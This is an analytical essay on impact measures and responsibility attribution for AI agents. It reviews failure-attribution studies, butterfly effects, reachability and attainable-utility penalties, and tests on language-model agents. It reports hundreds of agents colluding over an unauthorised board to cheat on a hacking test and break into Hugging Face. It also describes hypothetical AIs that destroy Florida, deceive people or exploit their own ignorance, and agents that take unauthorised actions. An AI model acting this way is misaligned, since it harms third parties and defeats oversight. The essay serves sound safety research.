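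Across five sets of failures, BLADE averaged 66.8% accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and 57.6% in identifying the responsible step, the best of eight methods. Three of those sets come from the larger Who&When Pro collection. According to *ReCast* (2026), the collection's builders made 12,326 failures by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping only the runs that then failed. Each failure therefore has a known cause, but the method excludes overdetermination, because a run that would have failed without the inserted error is left out. High accuracy on these sets is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on failures with several sufficient causes.

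Inserted errors may also be too easy to recognise. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that reads each step without seeing the others. For ALFAgent, a text-game agent in Who&When Pro, the classifier found the faulty step in all 311 runs, while the language model GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8%. ALFAgent's written reasoning also stops right after the inserted error in nearly every run.

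Xu and Gao then trained language models on the correct answers, and the models scored at least 99.7%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points, because they had learned to rely on where the reasoning stops. With that cue moved, the smaller models almost never found the error, while the larger ones still found it in about two-thirds of the runs. Guo and colleagues didn't test BLADE on ALFAgent, and they removed the records that gave away inserted errors in the systems they did use, so this result doesn't refute theirs, but it does make scores on natural failures more informative than scores on inserted ones.

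Experts may not agree on a single cause. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to independently mark every step that contributed to each of 289 failures. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. One reason is that the experts had different ideas of what the agents should have done, and attribution here depends on that default, as harm does. For example, an expert who expects an agent to search the web first will see a mistake if it starts by writing code, while an expert who accepts either approach won't.

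In and colleagues scored language models by how closely their ranking of steps matched the number of experts who had marked each step. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the hand-crafted system's failures, compared with 0.13 for random ranking. They conclude that earlier studies found language models poor at this task because those studies allowed only one correct answer. This is probably part of the explanation, but the new measure gives credit for partial agreement, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Some of the disagreement among the experts may also be error, since they, unlike those of Zhang and colleagues, never discussed their answers.

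Some methods test a step's contribution directly by deleting or replacing it and running the system again. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes a method called CAR that uses Shapley values to detect steps that duplicate each other's effect and steps that work only together. These two kinds of steps correspond to the two drug cases. Running the system again is easy when the task is a question about presidents' birthplaces, but usually impossible once agents have acted on the outside world.

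### Seven hundred agents and one break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a difficult test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate computing environments used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's own report gave no number, but the company called METR's figure accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

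For most of the 700 agents, removing that agent alone would probably have changed very little. So nearly every agent had an impact close to zero compared with its own inaction, as in Armstrong's example of the two AIs. If any one agent would have been enough to cause the effect, each would have a degree of responsibility of 1/700.

A few agents did much more than the rest. One set up the message board and later handed its work to another with a larger budget, which directed a good part of the research into cheating. A different agent found a way into Hugging Face that hundreds of others were using within hours. Even these agents may not have been indispensable. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so another agent might well have set one up if the first hadn't. The agent that set up the board would still be an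 actual cause of the break-in, as long as the attack depended on the board, because no other agent set up that board.

The agents were also not independent of each other. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident primarily to an internal research prototype, and Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Removing every copy of the prototype would have removed most of the activity, even though removing any one copy would have done little.

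People also contributed, partly by what they didn't do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as conceding that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI to study only the agents' behaviour, so their investigation did not assess the company's safeguards.

The division of responsibility for the same events can depend heavily on what we count as one cause, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the break-in required both a late response by the company and at least one of *n* attacking agents. If we add the causes in a random order, the company's late response completes the set needed for the break-in unless it comes first, so its Shapley value is *n*/(*n* + 1). With 700 agents, the company gets 700/701 of the responsibility, and all the agents together share the remaining 1/701. If we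 instead count the agents as a single cause because they ran on nearly the same model, the company and the model get half each.

For training, a developer may not need to divide the effect. Copies of one model follow the same policy, so the developer can compare what happens when all the copies act with what happens when none do, and penalise the model for the whole difference. This would also count an effect that either of two copies would have produced without the other. This method doesn't help when the agents belong to different companies, because no single developer can change how all of them behave.

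## What happens to the measure when effects spread unpredictably?

Investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face break-in because the agents left messages, but most consequences leave no such record. When an agent gives the cancer patient her drug, a nurse spends an extra minute at the bedside, drives home slightly later and holds up a few cars. Small delays like these soon change who is born, because the exact moment of conception determines which child a couple has. Krakovna notes that even taking a different route to work may have this effect.

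The weather also spreads small changes. The atmosphere is chaotic, so two nearly identical states of it grow apart roughly exponentially. This is called the butterfly effect, after the idea that a butterfly flapping its wings in Brazil can set off a tornado in Texas. Armstrong gives a more extreme example in *The mathematics of reduced impact*. If the plant in his garden were a different species, the atoms in the sun would be in different positions within eight minutes.

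### When every act gets the maximum score

Suppose an impact measure counts how many of a million physical variables differ from an inaction baseline. Giving the drug eventually changes all of them, and so does watering a plant or starting a war. Each of these acts scores one million, so the penalty can't influence which one the agent chooses. If the weight λ is high enough, the agent does nothing. Otherwise it behaves as if it had no penalty. Yudkowsky warned that this failure might appear only after training. The penalty seems to work on a weak agent because its model of the world contains few causal links, but then a more capable agent discovers the rest.

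When the penalty is already at its maximum, an agent also incurs no extra penalty for deliberate damage. If one hurricane will hit one of 1,000 equally likely stretches of coast, and any act reshuffles the weather, then after any act the probability that the hurricane lands somewhere other than it would have is 999/1,000. The probability is the same if the agent steers the hurricane onto a particular city, so a measure based only on whether the landing place has changed adds no penalty for the steering.

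Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, illustrates this worry with an example in *Test Cases for Impact Regularisation Methods*. An AI has to cool a data centre, and can do so normally or by starting an ice age. The ice age cools the building more efficiently and disturbs individual air molecules as much as normal cooling does, so an impact measure based on molecules gives the AI no reason to avoid it.

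### The sneeze and the hurricane

In the comments on Armstrong's 2012 post, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that only answers questions. Someone asks it whether a certain computer program ever halts, and it answers yes. The answer makes the reader sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. To return the world to its baseline, the AI breaks out and destroys Florida, matching the effects of a hurricane as closely as it can.

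Christiano replied that the penalty compares the AI's beliefs about the two worlds. The sneeze may change whether a hurricane occurs, but the AI has no idea in which direction, so it assigns the hurricane the same probability with or without the sneeze. He suggested thinking of a hurricane as depending on whether an odd or even number of a million small events happen. Changing any one event changes the result, but someone who knows nothing about even one of the others can't predict the result.

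We can calculate how much the agent's own event matters to its prediction. If it assigns a probability $p_i$ to each of the other events, and the events are independent, its act changes the predicted probability of a hurricane by

$$\prod_i |2p_i - 1|$$

The table applies this to 100 other events.

| Agent's confidence about each of the other events | Change in the predicted probability |
|---|---|
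| 100% | 100% |
| 99.9% | 82% |
| 99% | 13% |
| 90% | 0.00000002% |

For real weather, which has a vast number of inputs, this strongly supports Christiano. Another commenter, Wedrifid, objected that the sneeze would still make the difference in the actual world, regardless of what anyone knew. That is true, but the AI can't act on a difference it can't predict.

Wedrifid then described an answer whose effects chaos doesn't hide, because they are predictable. Answering the question about the program might settle a theorem, which leads to new physics and then to a new energy technology. Yudkowsky said his own example of such an answer would have been one that predictably makes a researcher break up with a partner, after which the AI does everything it can to reunite them.

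Christiano responded with a much narrower design. The AI would sit in an insulated box and minimise only its effects on the outside world during the next hour. After half an hour its operators would burn everything except the stored answer, which they would read only once the hour was over. Yudkowsky asked whether the design's safety came entirely from the time limit, the short answer and the fire, rather than from the impact measure. Christiano said he was only formalising "stay in the box", and had argued only that butterfly effects were no obstacle to it. He seems right on that point, but most of what makes an AI useful is predictable, so his argument does not address the harder part of the problem.

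### Different probabilities or different outcomes

Armstrong's post had already specified the order of the calculation that Christiano relied on. The AI estimates the probability of an outcome with the second AI running, estimates it again without the second AI running, and then subtracts. If it estimated the difference directly, it would predict that some hurricane had moved and report a large impact, even if it could not predict where.

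Suppose a town has a 10% chance of a storm next year whether or not the agent acts. If the two outcomes are independent, there are four possibilities:

| | Storm without the act | No storm without the act |
|---|---|---|
| **Storm with the act** | 1% | 9% |
| **No storm with the act** | 9% | 81% |

The difference in probability is 10% − 10% = 0, but the chance that the outcomes differ is 9% + 9% = 18%. The two totals of 10% are consistent with any chance of a difference from 0 to 20%, just as the totals in a medical trial do not determine how many patients the treatment harmed.

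Chaos gives a physical reason for assuming independence here. Park, in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, compares the possible states of the weather to a drop of ink in a glass of water, which stirring eventually spreads evenly wherever the drop starts. The exact states in which a butterfly flaps and those in which it doesn't both spread until the same share of each leads to a tornado. Changing the flap can therefore change whether a tornado occurs while leaving its probability effectively unchanged. The mathematics describes an idealised deterministic system, and Park acknowledges that real weather is more complicated, partly because small disturbances don't always grow to the same degree.

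The two comparisons reward very different behaviour. In this table, the agent is powerful enough to control the weather, and a lower figure means a lower penalty.

| What the agent does | Difference in probability | Chance that the outcomes differ |
|---|---|---|
| Does its task and leaves the weather alone | 0% | 18% |
| Prevents every storm | 10% | 10% |
| Makes sure there is a storm | 90% | 90% |
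| Recreates the weather that would have happened | 0% | 0% |
| Rolls a ten-sided die and makes a storm on a 1 | 0% | 18% |

If the penalty is the chance that the outcomes differ, an agent that has disturbed the weather can lower its penalty by taking control of it. Preventing every storm lowers the penalty more than leaving the weather alone, and recreating the storms that would have happened otherwise lowers it further, which is what the AI did to Florida. Penalizing the difference in probability removes this incentive, but an agent that has taken control of the weather and rolls a die to decide whether a storm hits the town then gets the same penalty as one that has left the weather alone.

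Neither comparison suits every problem. For a person who may or may not walk in, Krakovna suggested keeping the random events the same in both worlds, an idea she discussed again on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021). This doesn't help with a chaotic atmosphere, because the agent's own disturbance grows even if every random event stays the same. The designer would have to hold the person's choice fixed and average over the weather, and so decide in advance which uncertainties to treat in each way.

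People who look back at a storm face the same choice. Storms are rare, so if one struck after a butterfly flapped its wings, it probably wouldn't have struck without the flap. But this is equally true of every other butterfly. The forum post *Does butterfly affect?* argued that the flap caused nothing, because we should judge it against the whole range of worlds that might have occurred. A commenter answered that a counterfactual in Pearl's sense holds everything else fixed, so the flap did cause the storm, though no more than countless other events did. Park thinks the ordinary idea of causation doesn't determine who is right.

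### Counting only what the agent can foresee

A penalty on differences in probability counts only effects that the agent can foresee, even if only as probabilities. Yudkowsky worried that this confuses the world with the agent's knowledge of it, and asked whether an agent could then release a poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt.

Suppose the poison will kill one unknown person in a city of a million, so each resident's risk of death rises by one in a million. If the penalty is the largest change for any one person, the poison is barely penalized. If the penalty is the sum of the changes, it equals one whole death. The sneeze still gets no penalty, because it changes who dies in storms without raising anybody's risk. So a measure that counts only foreseeable effects can still penalize the poisoner, but it must include very small differences in risk. If the model's estimates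 are off by one in 100,000 per person, the errors could add up to ten deaths and hide the real one. Rounding small differences down to zero would remove those errors, but it would also remove the penalty for the poison.

It is harder to stop an agent from benefiting from its own ignorance. In a hypothetical case, a river is about to flood one of two villages, and opening a sluice would send the water to the other. An agent that hasn't read the river gauge thinks each village has a 50% chance of flooding whether or not it opens the sluice, so its measured impact is zero. If it reads the gauge and learns which village is in danger, opening the sluice lowers that village's estimated risk from 100% to 0% and raises the other's from 0% to 100%. An agent that wants to open the sluice for an unrelated reason therefore does better if it doesn't read the gauge.

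Armstrong and Levinstein count the agent's ignorance as an advantage, because it helps to separate accidental effects from deliberate ones. This is reasonable, because an agent has to know where a hurricane will go to aim it at a city, and that knowledge shows up in its probabilities. The argument works only if the agent calculates its penalty with the same model it uses for planning. If the penalty came from a weaker model, the agent could choose a sneeze that sends the hurricane to the city and incur no penalty.

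Such steering may be a real danger with a sufficiently capable agent. In a weather model, meteorologists have found small changes to the starting conditions that give Hurricane Fiona a track like Hurricane Sandy's. The model was too coarse to represent the hurricane's core, and the result doesn't show that anyone could make the same changes to the real atmosphere. But a commenter on *Does butterfly affect?* pointed out that weather looks random only because of what forecasters don't know, and that a much better forecaster could use a single wingbeat to steer it.

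Krakovna considered limiting how well the agent can predict the effects of its actions. She noted that this would make the agent less useful, and that a limit at the human level could be dangerous, because people can't perceive some poisonous gases. Filan preferred looking inside the system for signs that it is trying to influence something it should leave alone, though he thought this might first require several philosophical advances.

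Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's formulas takes the difference between an ideal predictor's two probabilities, then averages that difference over what the agent thinks those probabilities might be. This solves the problem of the sluice, because the agent knows that an ideal predictor would have read the gauge and seen one village's risk rise from 0% to 100%, whichever village it is. But an ideal predictor may also know which storm the sneeze prevents, in which case the formula penalises the agent for the sneeze. Averaging before taking the difference avoids that penalty but misses the effect of the sluice.

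Foresight also changes how we judge a harmless-looking act. In an example from Armstrong and Levinstein, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who votes for Alice partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins by one vote. They don't want this to count as high impact, since many small things could have swung such a close election. Filan was less sure, because an AI free to decide many close outcomes could strongly influence important features of the world. He also described a variant in which the AI can change the vote by cooking a wonderful breakfast that nobody else can make. His instinct was that it should make a normal breakfast instead, which he took as a reason for caution in the original case too.

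### Choosing which features matter

Filan suggested that a measure might handle the ice age by ignoring individual air molecules and using regional averages. This is coarse-graining, the same idea as Armstrong's grouping of worlds by a long list of measurements. Armstrong and Levinstein think that restraining a superintelligent AI would take millions or even billions of features. A billion yes-or-no features have 2 to the power of a billion possible combinations, and an AI that disturbs the world on a large scale would find it very hard to leave every feature looking undisturbed. The designer has to leave out anything too closely tied to the AI, such as its own electricity use, but could include the whole country's electricity use if normal variation hides the AI's share.

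Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty, which measures the largest change in the probability of any one combination of features, has a flaw when effects spread unpredictably. Suppose an AI raises the probability of a hurricane in Florida from 10% to 100%, while 100 other features remain as unpredictable as independent coin tosses. Every complete combination is then extremely improbable with or without the AI, and the largest change is 0.9 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻³¹. The penalty can be large for an AI that forces the whole world into one predictable state, but it is negligible for one that reliably causes the hurricane and leaves everything else to chance. Adding up the absolute changes over all combinations and halving the total gives 0.9, which matches the increase in the hurricane's probability. They mention that softer versions of their formula might work, and a designer would need one in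 this case.

In the discussion of his earlier post, Armstrong wanted features that react unpredictably to small disturbances but predictably to large ones. For instance, he thought an AI might foresee how its success would move a stock index, but probably not how it would change the index's volatility. If the AI could foresee the change in volatility too, he expected it to do nothing. He called this a tall order.

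Even a long list can miss the important change. In another of Filan's test cases, ordinary cooling of the data centre moves some hurricanes to uninhabited land. The AI could instead send the same number of hurricanes to industrial countries, to stop them from emitting the greenhouse gases that make its job harder. A measure that uses the total number of hurricanes gives both plans the same score. The designer has to know that the hurricanes' location matters and include it in the measure.

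A list of features chosen without any judgement about what matters can't distinguish a large change from a small one. Suppose there are four possible worlds: the ordinary one, one in which Jupiter's moon Io is a millimetre out of place in its orbit, one in which Florida is destroyed, and one in which both have happened. A yes-or-no feature assigns yes or no to each world, so there are 16 possible features. Any two worlds differ on exactly eight of them, so moving Io by a millimetre has the same measured impact as destroying Florida. This result, known as the ugly duckling theorem, holds for any number of worlds.

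The set of features we get from one feature by relabelling the worlds is called its orbit. If the list includes every member of an orbit, it treats all pairs of worlds alike. To make Florida count for more than Io, the designer has to drop some features from the orbits or give them less weight, and the four labels give no reason to prefer one way of doing this over another. Physics can give some reasons, since a hurricane moves more matter than a sneeze, but it doesn't explain why a city matters more than an equal volume of Jupiter's atmosphere. Measures based on an agent's future options need a similar choice of which options to count.

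### Cluelessness

Moral philosophers face a version of this problem. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Hitler. Lenman used the case against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. If nearly every act changes who is born for the rest of history, the consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total, and we have almost no idea which acts are right.

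Unforeseeable effects, which are usually said to cancel, do so only in expectation. Suppose an act has a foreseeable benefit of 10, along with a million independent later effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The later effects have an expected sum of zero, but the actual sum will typically be around 1,000 in one direction or the other. The act is still the better choice on average, but luck will almost entirely determine the outcome.

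Lenman doubted that we may assign equal probabilities merely because we are ignorant. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), defended doing so in simple cases, such as helping an old lady across the road. Helping her might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might not helping her, and we have no reason to think either more likely. Park's argument strengthens this defence for the weather. Chaotic systems make the probabilities equal whatever reasonably smooth probabilities we start from, so we don't have to infer from ignorance that they are equal.

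But equal probabilities don't help someone who thinks that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen argue in *The Paralysis Argument* (2021) that such a person should do as little as possible, because ordinary acts will cause many deaths as well as prevent many. The harm penalty from *Counterfactual harm* has the same problem. In the storm example, the act causes a storm in 9% of cases and prevents one in another 9%. The penalty includes the storms the act causes and isn't reduced by the ones it prevents. With enough storms, an agent with any fixed positive λ would do nothing rather than give the cancer patient her drug.

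Greaves thought that other cases are complex. Giving out malaria nets saves children, and this affects population, economic growth and politics. We have reasons to expect some of these effects to be good and others bad, and we don't know how to weigh those reasons. The effects don't cancel, because the good and bad possibilities aren't symmetrical. Greaves suggested that a reasonable person might have a range of probabilities for such effects instead of a single one. In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Mogensen showed that if one option is clearly better than another only when it comes out ahead on every probability in the range, we may be unable to say that donating to prevent malaria is better than donating to grant the wishes of sick children.

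Measuring impact doesn't require judging whether an effect is good, which makes it easier in one way. A general cure for cancer would clearly change the world's population a great deal, whether or not that is welcome. But measurement becomes harder when the agent doesn't know the direction of a change. Suppose the agent is sure that the cure will change the risk of a major war by five percentage points, but thinks an increase and a decrease are equally likely. If it averages the possible outcomes before comparing, as Armstrong proposed, the increase and decrease cancel and the measured effect on war is zero.

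## Can impact be measured without sorting the effects at all?

All the measures so far compare descriptions of the world, so somebody has to decide which parts of the description count. Alexander Turner (TurnTrout) argued in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019) that measuring impact should not start from these descriptions. To call something a side effect, we need a goal that it is incidental to and a way to divide the world into separate effects, but people can tell that something matters without first specifying either. Losing your keys or failing an important exam changes very little physically, yet it feels significant because of what you can no longer do. Turner therefore treats impact as a change in someone's ability to get what they want.

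Three methods measure an AI agent's impact without sorting its effects. Relative reachability is based on which states of the world the agent could still bring about, and attainable utility preservation is based on how well it could pursue a set of other goals. The future-tasks approach rewards the agent for keeping later tasks possible.

### What the agent can still reach

An older measure asks only whether the agent could return to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as

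$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy *π* takes to get from *x* to *y*, and γ is again the discount factor. If γ is 0.9 and the quickest route takes two steps, the reachability is 0.81. If no route exists, it is 0. The deviation is then $1-R(s_t;b_t)$, called unreachability.

Any irreversible act raises the unreachability deviation to its maximum of 1, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no larger than for breaking one. In the gridworld with the box, the agent can't restore the original state whichever way it pushes, so the penalty is the same for pushing the box into a corner, where it stays for good, as for pushing it to the side. Unreachability failed this test with every baseline.

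Relative reachability corrects the fault by looking at all states, not only the baseline:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;b_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(b_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

Relative reachability averages how much harder each state has become to reach. Pushing a box into a corner makes every state in which the box is elsewhere unreachable, so it gets a larger penalty than pushing the box to the side.

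Attainable utility replaces the states with a set $\mathcal{R}$ of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other goals the agent might have had:

$$d_{AU}(s_t;b_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\big|V_r(b_t)-V_r(s_t)\big|$$

Here $V_r(s)$ is the most reward *r* that the agent could collect from state *s* if it pursued only *r*. The absolute value means that gains count as well as losses. Turner wants to penalise gains because an agent that acquires money or control becomes better at almost every goal. He also argues that no agent can avoid the penalty entirely. If the set contains every computable goal, an action that changes the agent's prospects for its own goal also changes its prospects for at least one other.

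### Three goals for one patient

In an invented example, the agent has two drugs that destroy the tumour, one safe and one lethal. It must give one today or lose the chance to. Afterwards it could pursue any of three goals: getting the patient home, back to work, or up a mountain. The table shows how many months each would take and the resulting value, with γ at 0.9 per month. The agent receives 1 point when it first achieves each goal, so reachability and attainable utility use the same values.

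| Goal | No treatment | Safe drug | Lethal drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 1 month: 0.90 | 1 month: 0.90 | Never: 0 |
| Work | Never: 0 | 2 months: 0.81 | Never: 0 |
| Mountain | Never: 0 | 5 months: 0.59 | Never: 0 |

With no treatment as the baseline, relative reachability gives the safe drug a penalty of 0, because no goal becomes harder. The lethal drug gets (0.90 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.30. Attainable utility also gives the lethal drug 0.30, but it gives the safe drug (0 + 0.81 + 0.59)/3 = 0.47. An agent whose reward depends only on the tumour therefore picks the safe drug under relative reachability and the lethal one under attainable utility. Neither measure depends on how the drug killed the patient, so versions (a) and (b) of the cancer case get the same score.

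The result changes if the agent could also treat her tomorrow. The values are based on the best the agent could still do, so a baseline in which it waits a day includes almost the full value of the cure. The safe drug then gets almost no penalty under either measure. The lethal drug gets a penalty of about (0.90 + 0.81 + 0.59)/3 = 0.77, because it destroys the chance of a cure. So counting gains does the most harm when the agent has only one chance to help.

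The example's result also depends on the choice of goals, all of which the patient would want. Plain relative reachability gives every state equal weight, including those in which she has a tumour. Suppose the model has four states: alive or dead, with or without the tumour, and γ is 1. Without treatment today, she can be alive with the tumour and later dead with it. Either drug puts both of those states out of reach by destroying the tumour, so each gets a penalty of 2/4. The measure therefore separates the cure from the death by direction only if the goals already exclude the tumour.

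### Rewarding future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues derived a similar measure from the reason why side effects matter, which is that people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. When the agent finishes its current task, it receives a bonus for how well it could do an unknown next one. In their simplest version, the bonus is

$$\beta\sum_i F(i)\,V_i(s_T)$$

where *F*(*i*) is the probability of future task *i* and β is the importance of future tasks. They give all possible goal states equal probability and choose the highest β that still lets the agent finish its current task.

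This bonus encourages the agent to make future tasks easier by any means, including taking the sushi away from the hungry person. The full version therefore adds an imaginary second agent that starts from the baseline state. Both agents have to reach the goal before the bonus counts, and the faster one waits. The value becomes

$$V_i(s_T,b_T)=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_T),\,N_i(b_T))}\big]$$

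where $N_i$ is the number of steps to goal *i*. In a world without chance, this is simply the smaller of the two agents' values.

For the patient's three goals, with β set to 1, the simple bonus is 0.77 after the safe drug, 0.30 without treatment and 0 after the lethal drug. The full version gives 0.30, 0.30 and 0, so it neither rewards nor penalises the cure. In a world without chance, relative reachability with the same baseline creates the same incentives, because both measures count losses and ignore gains.

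### The agent's options or the patient's

The values in the example describe what the agent could do for the patient. If the agent can only dispense drugs, it can't get anyone home or up a mountain, so all nine values are 0 and her death adds nothing to the measured impact. Turner's idea was about people's ability to get what they want, but his measure uses the agent's own ability as a stand-in. That is reasonable for a factory robot, because a broken conveyor belt hampers both the robot and its owner, but a patient's death may not hamper the agent at all.

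A designer could measure the patient's options instead, but would then need a model of what she is able to do. The result would also depend on whether the measure uses her real options or those she believes she has. In a comment on TurnTrout's post, johnswentworth noted that people's goals can refer to things that exist only in their picture of the world, such as happy ghosts. An agent that preserves what people think they can achieve has a reason to deceive them. Turner gave the example of a driver who is about to realise that the road ends at a cliff. The realisation would lower her estimate of her prospects, so the agent distracts her. Similarly, a medical agent could protect a patient's hopes by hiding her diagnosis.

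Tong and colleagues took a simpler approach in their gridworlds with vats. An agent that steps into a vat stays trapped until the episode ends, so it learns from experience that being in a vat is bad. Their method then uses the agent's learned values to judge the other person's situation as if the agent were in it. This made the agent rescue people it had left in the vats when it had only the side-effect penalty. But the method works because the agent and the person have the same body and the same use for freedom. An agent that can't die of kidney failure has no comparable experience from which to judge a kidney patient's situation.

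Tong and colleagues also report that their agent took a detour to avoid smashing an empty vat during a rescue. But on that map, 52% of the vats survived on average with both the side-effect penalty and the empathy term, compared with 56% with the empathy term alone. On another map with a trapped person, about 50% survived either way. The penalty had a clear benefit only on maps where nobody needed help.

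### The SafeLife experiments

The largest early test of attainable utility used SafeLife, a game from Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). The game builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. An agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. A small disturbance can spread into a large one, which makes the game harder than the earlier gridworlds. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contrasts SafeLife, where an agent can do damage in many ways, with those gridworlds, which each had a single, immediate side effect.

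Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, gave the agent this reward for taking action *a* in state *s*:

$$R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{R_i\in\mathcal{R}}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could earn under auxiliary reward *i* if it took action *a* and then pursued only that reward. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, so the formula uses a stepwise baseline. They also proved that the formula penalises easily reversible changes only lightly. If the agent can get from either of two states to the other with certainty in at most *k* steps, the best achievable total of any reward between 0 and 1 differs between the two states by at most $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$. With their γ of 0.97 and a *k* of 10, this bound is about 8.8, while the largest possible total is 33.3.

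The agent in the main experiments had only one auxiliary goal, which nobody chose by hand. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network called an autoencoder then learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number, and that number became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this reward, then about 3.9 million learning its real task with the penalty, as λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

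In three of the four tasks, the agent built patterns of grey cells in marked areas, and in the fourth it removed red cells. It got no reward for green cells. A score hidden from the agent measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without it.

Turner and colleagues compared five agents. Two used standard learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, without a penalty. A third had the attainable-utility penalty, and a fourth had the same penalty with a cruder auxiliary goal, a random weighting of the pixels. The fifth was penalized for every cell that differed from the starting state. For each task, they generated four sets of eight levels and trained each agent several times per set. The table compares the two main penalties with PPO or with each other.

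| Task | Side effects with attainable utility, as a share of PPO's | Reward with attainable utility | Starting-state penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build, easy | 28% | Higher than PPO | Few side effects, lower reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar to PPO | Far fewer side effects, lower reward |
| Build among more green cells | 63% | Lower than PPO | Fewer side effects, lower reward |
| Build while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's | Usually no reward at all |

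In the first three tasks the world is static, so the starting state is a good guide to where the green cells should be. The simple penalty protected them at least as well as attainable utility did, but the agent earned less reward. The penalty failed in the fourth task, where yellow cells keep appearing whatever the agent does. This is the strongest result for attainable utility, because most real environments also change on their own.

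Surprisingly, one arbitrary goal was enough. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern makes most goals harder to achieve, so nearly any single goal can be used to detect the damage. But they could not explain why agents with four or eight auxiliary goals did worse, even though more goals had helped in small gridworlds. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In a separate set of runs on the easy building task, the same settings left just over half of PPO's side effects, not 28%. At high values of λ, the agent stopped moving. In the main comparison, Turner and colleagues tested the agents on their training levels.

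### Language-model agents

Most work since then has still used small simulated worlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes impact measures as limited to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds, because they require the agent to observe the state of the world, which an agent working on the open internet can't do. Turner and colleagues had named environments that the agent can only partly observe as an open problem in 2020.

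A language model that manages somebody's email also has no table of values for other goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the attainable-utility penalty but replace the goals with overseers, such as smaller language models that score each proposed action. With $q_i(s,a)$ for the score from overseer *i* and $a_0$ for a cautious default action, the penalty is

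$$\sum_i \big|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

The weight λ rises after a bad outcome and falls slowly after good ones, so the rate of bad outcomes settles near a value chosen in advance.

They tested this on 300 programming tasks in which the most thorough of three solutions often contained a deliberately planted flaw. Always choosing that solution deployed a flawed one 55% of the time and solved 29% of the tasks. With a target of 5%, the method let through flaws in 5.0% of cases and solved 14.3%. Always choosing the most cautious solution would have solved 12% with no planted flaws. The control over the error rate is impressive, but at this setting most of the safety came from caution. The penalty also measures disagreement with the overseers' view of the default and no longer measures anyone's options. Because it counts all changes, it penalizes even a solution that every overseer prefers to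 the default.

Other tests of language-model agents do sort effects, by whether the user authorised them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and checked each run for unauthorised actions, such as writing to the wrong person. These occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and averaged 8.4% in the other kinds of task. It is easier to check whether an action was authorised than whether it removed options, at least when a benchmark's designers have written down what each user allowed.

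Some safeguards still rely on reversibility. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a system called POLAR blocks tool calls whose actions are hard to reverse, while another, Progent, gives each call only the access it needs. A block on irreversible actions resembles the old unreachability measure and can have the same weakness, since one necessary email is as irreversible as a thousand unnecessary ones. Asking the user would often help more, but in the same paper's tests, none of the trained models learned to ask which contact the user meant.

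### Distant vases and second machines

Some effects don't change the agent's own options. In the comments on Vika's post, Turner gave the example of a vase that breaks on the other side of the planet. Suppose the agent would need a thousand steps to reach the vase. With γ at 0.97, a goal worth 1 point on arrival has a present value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, so losing it makes almost no difference. A γ closer to 1 would help, but only for things the agent could use. Turner accepts the objection and concludes that penalising such effects would require telling the agent what people care about.

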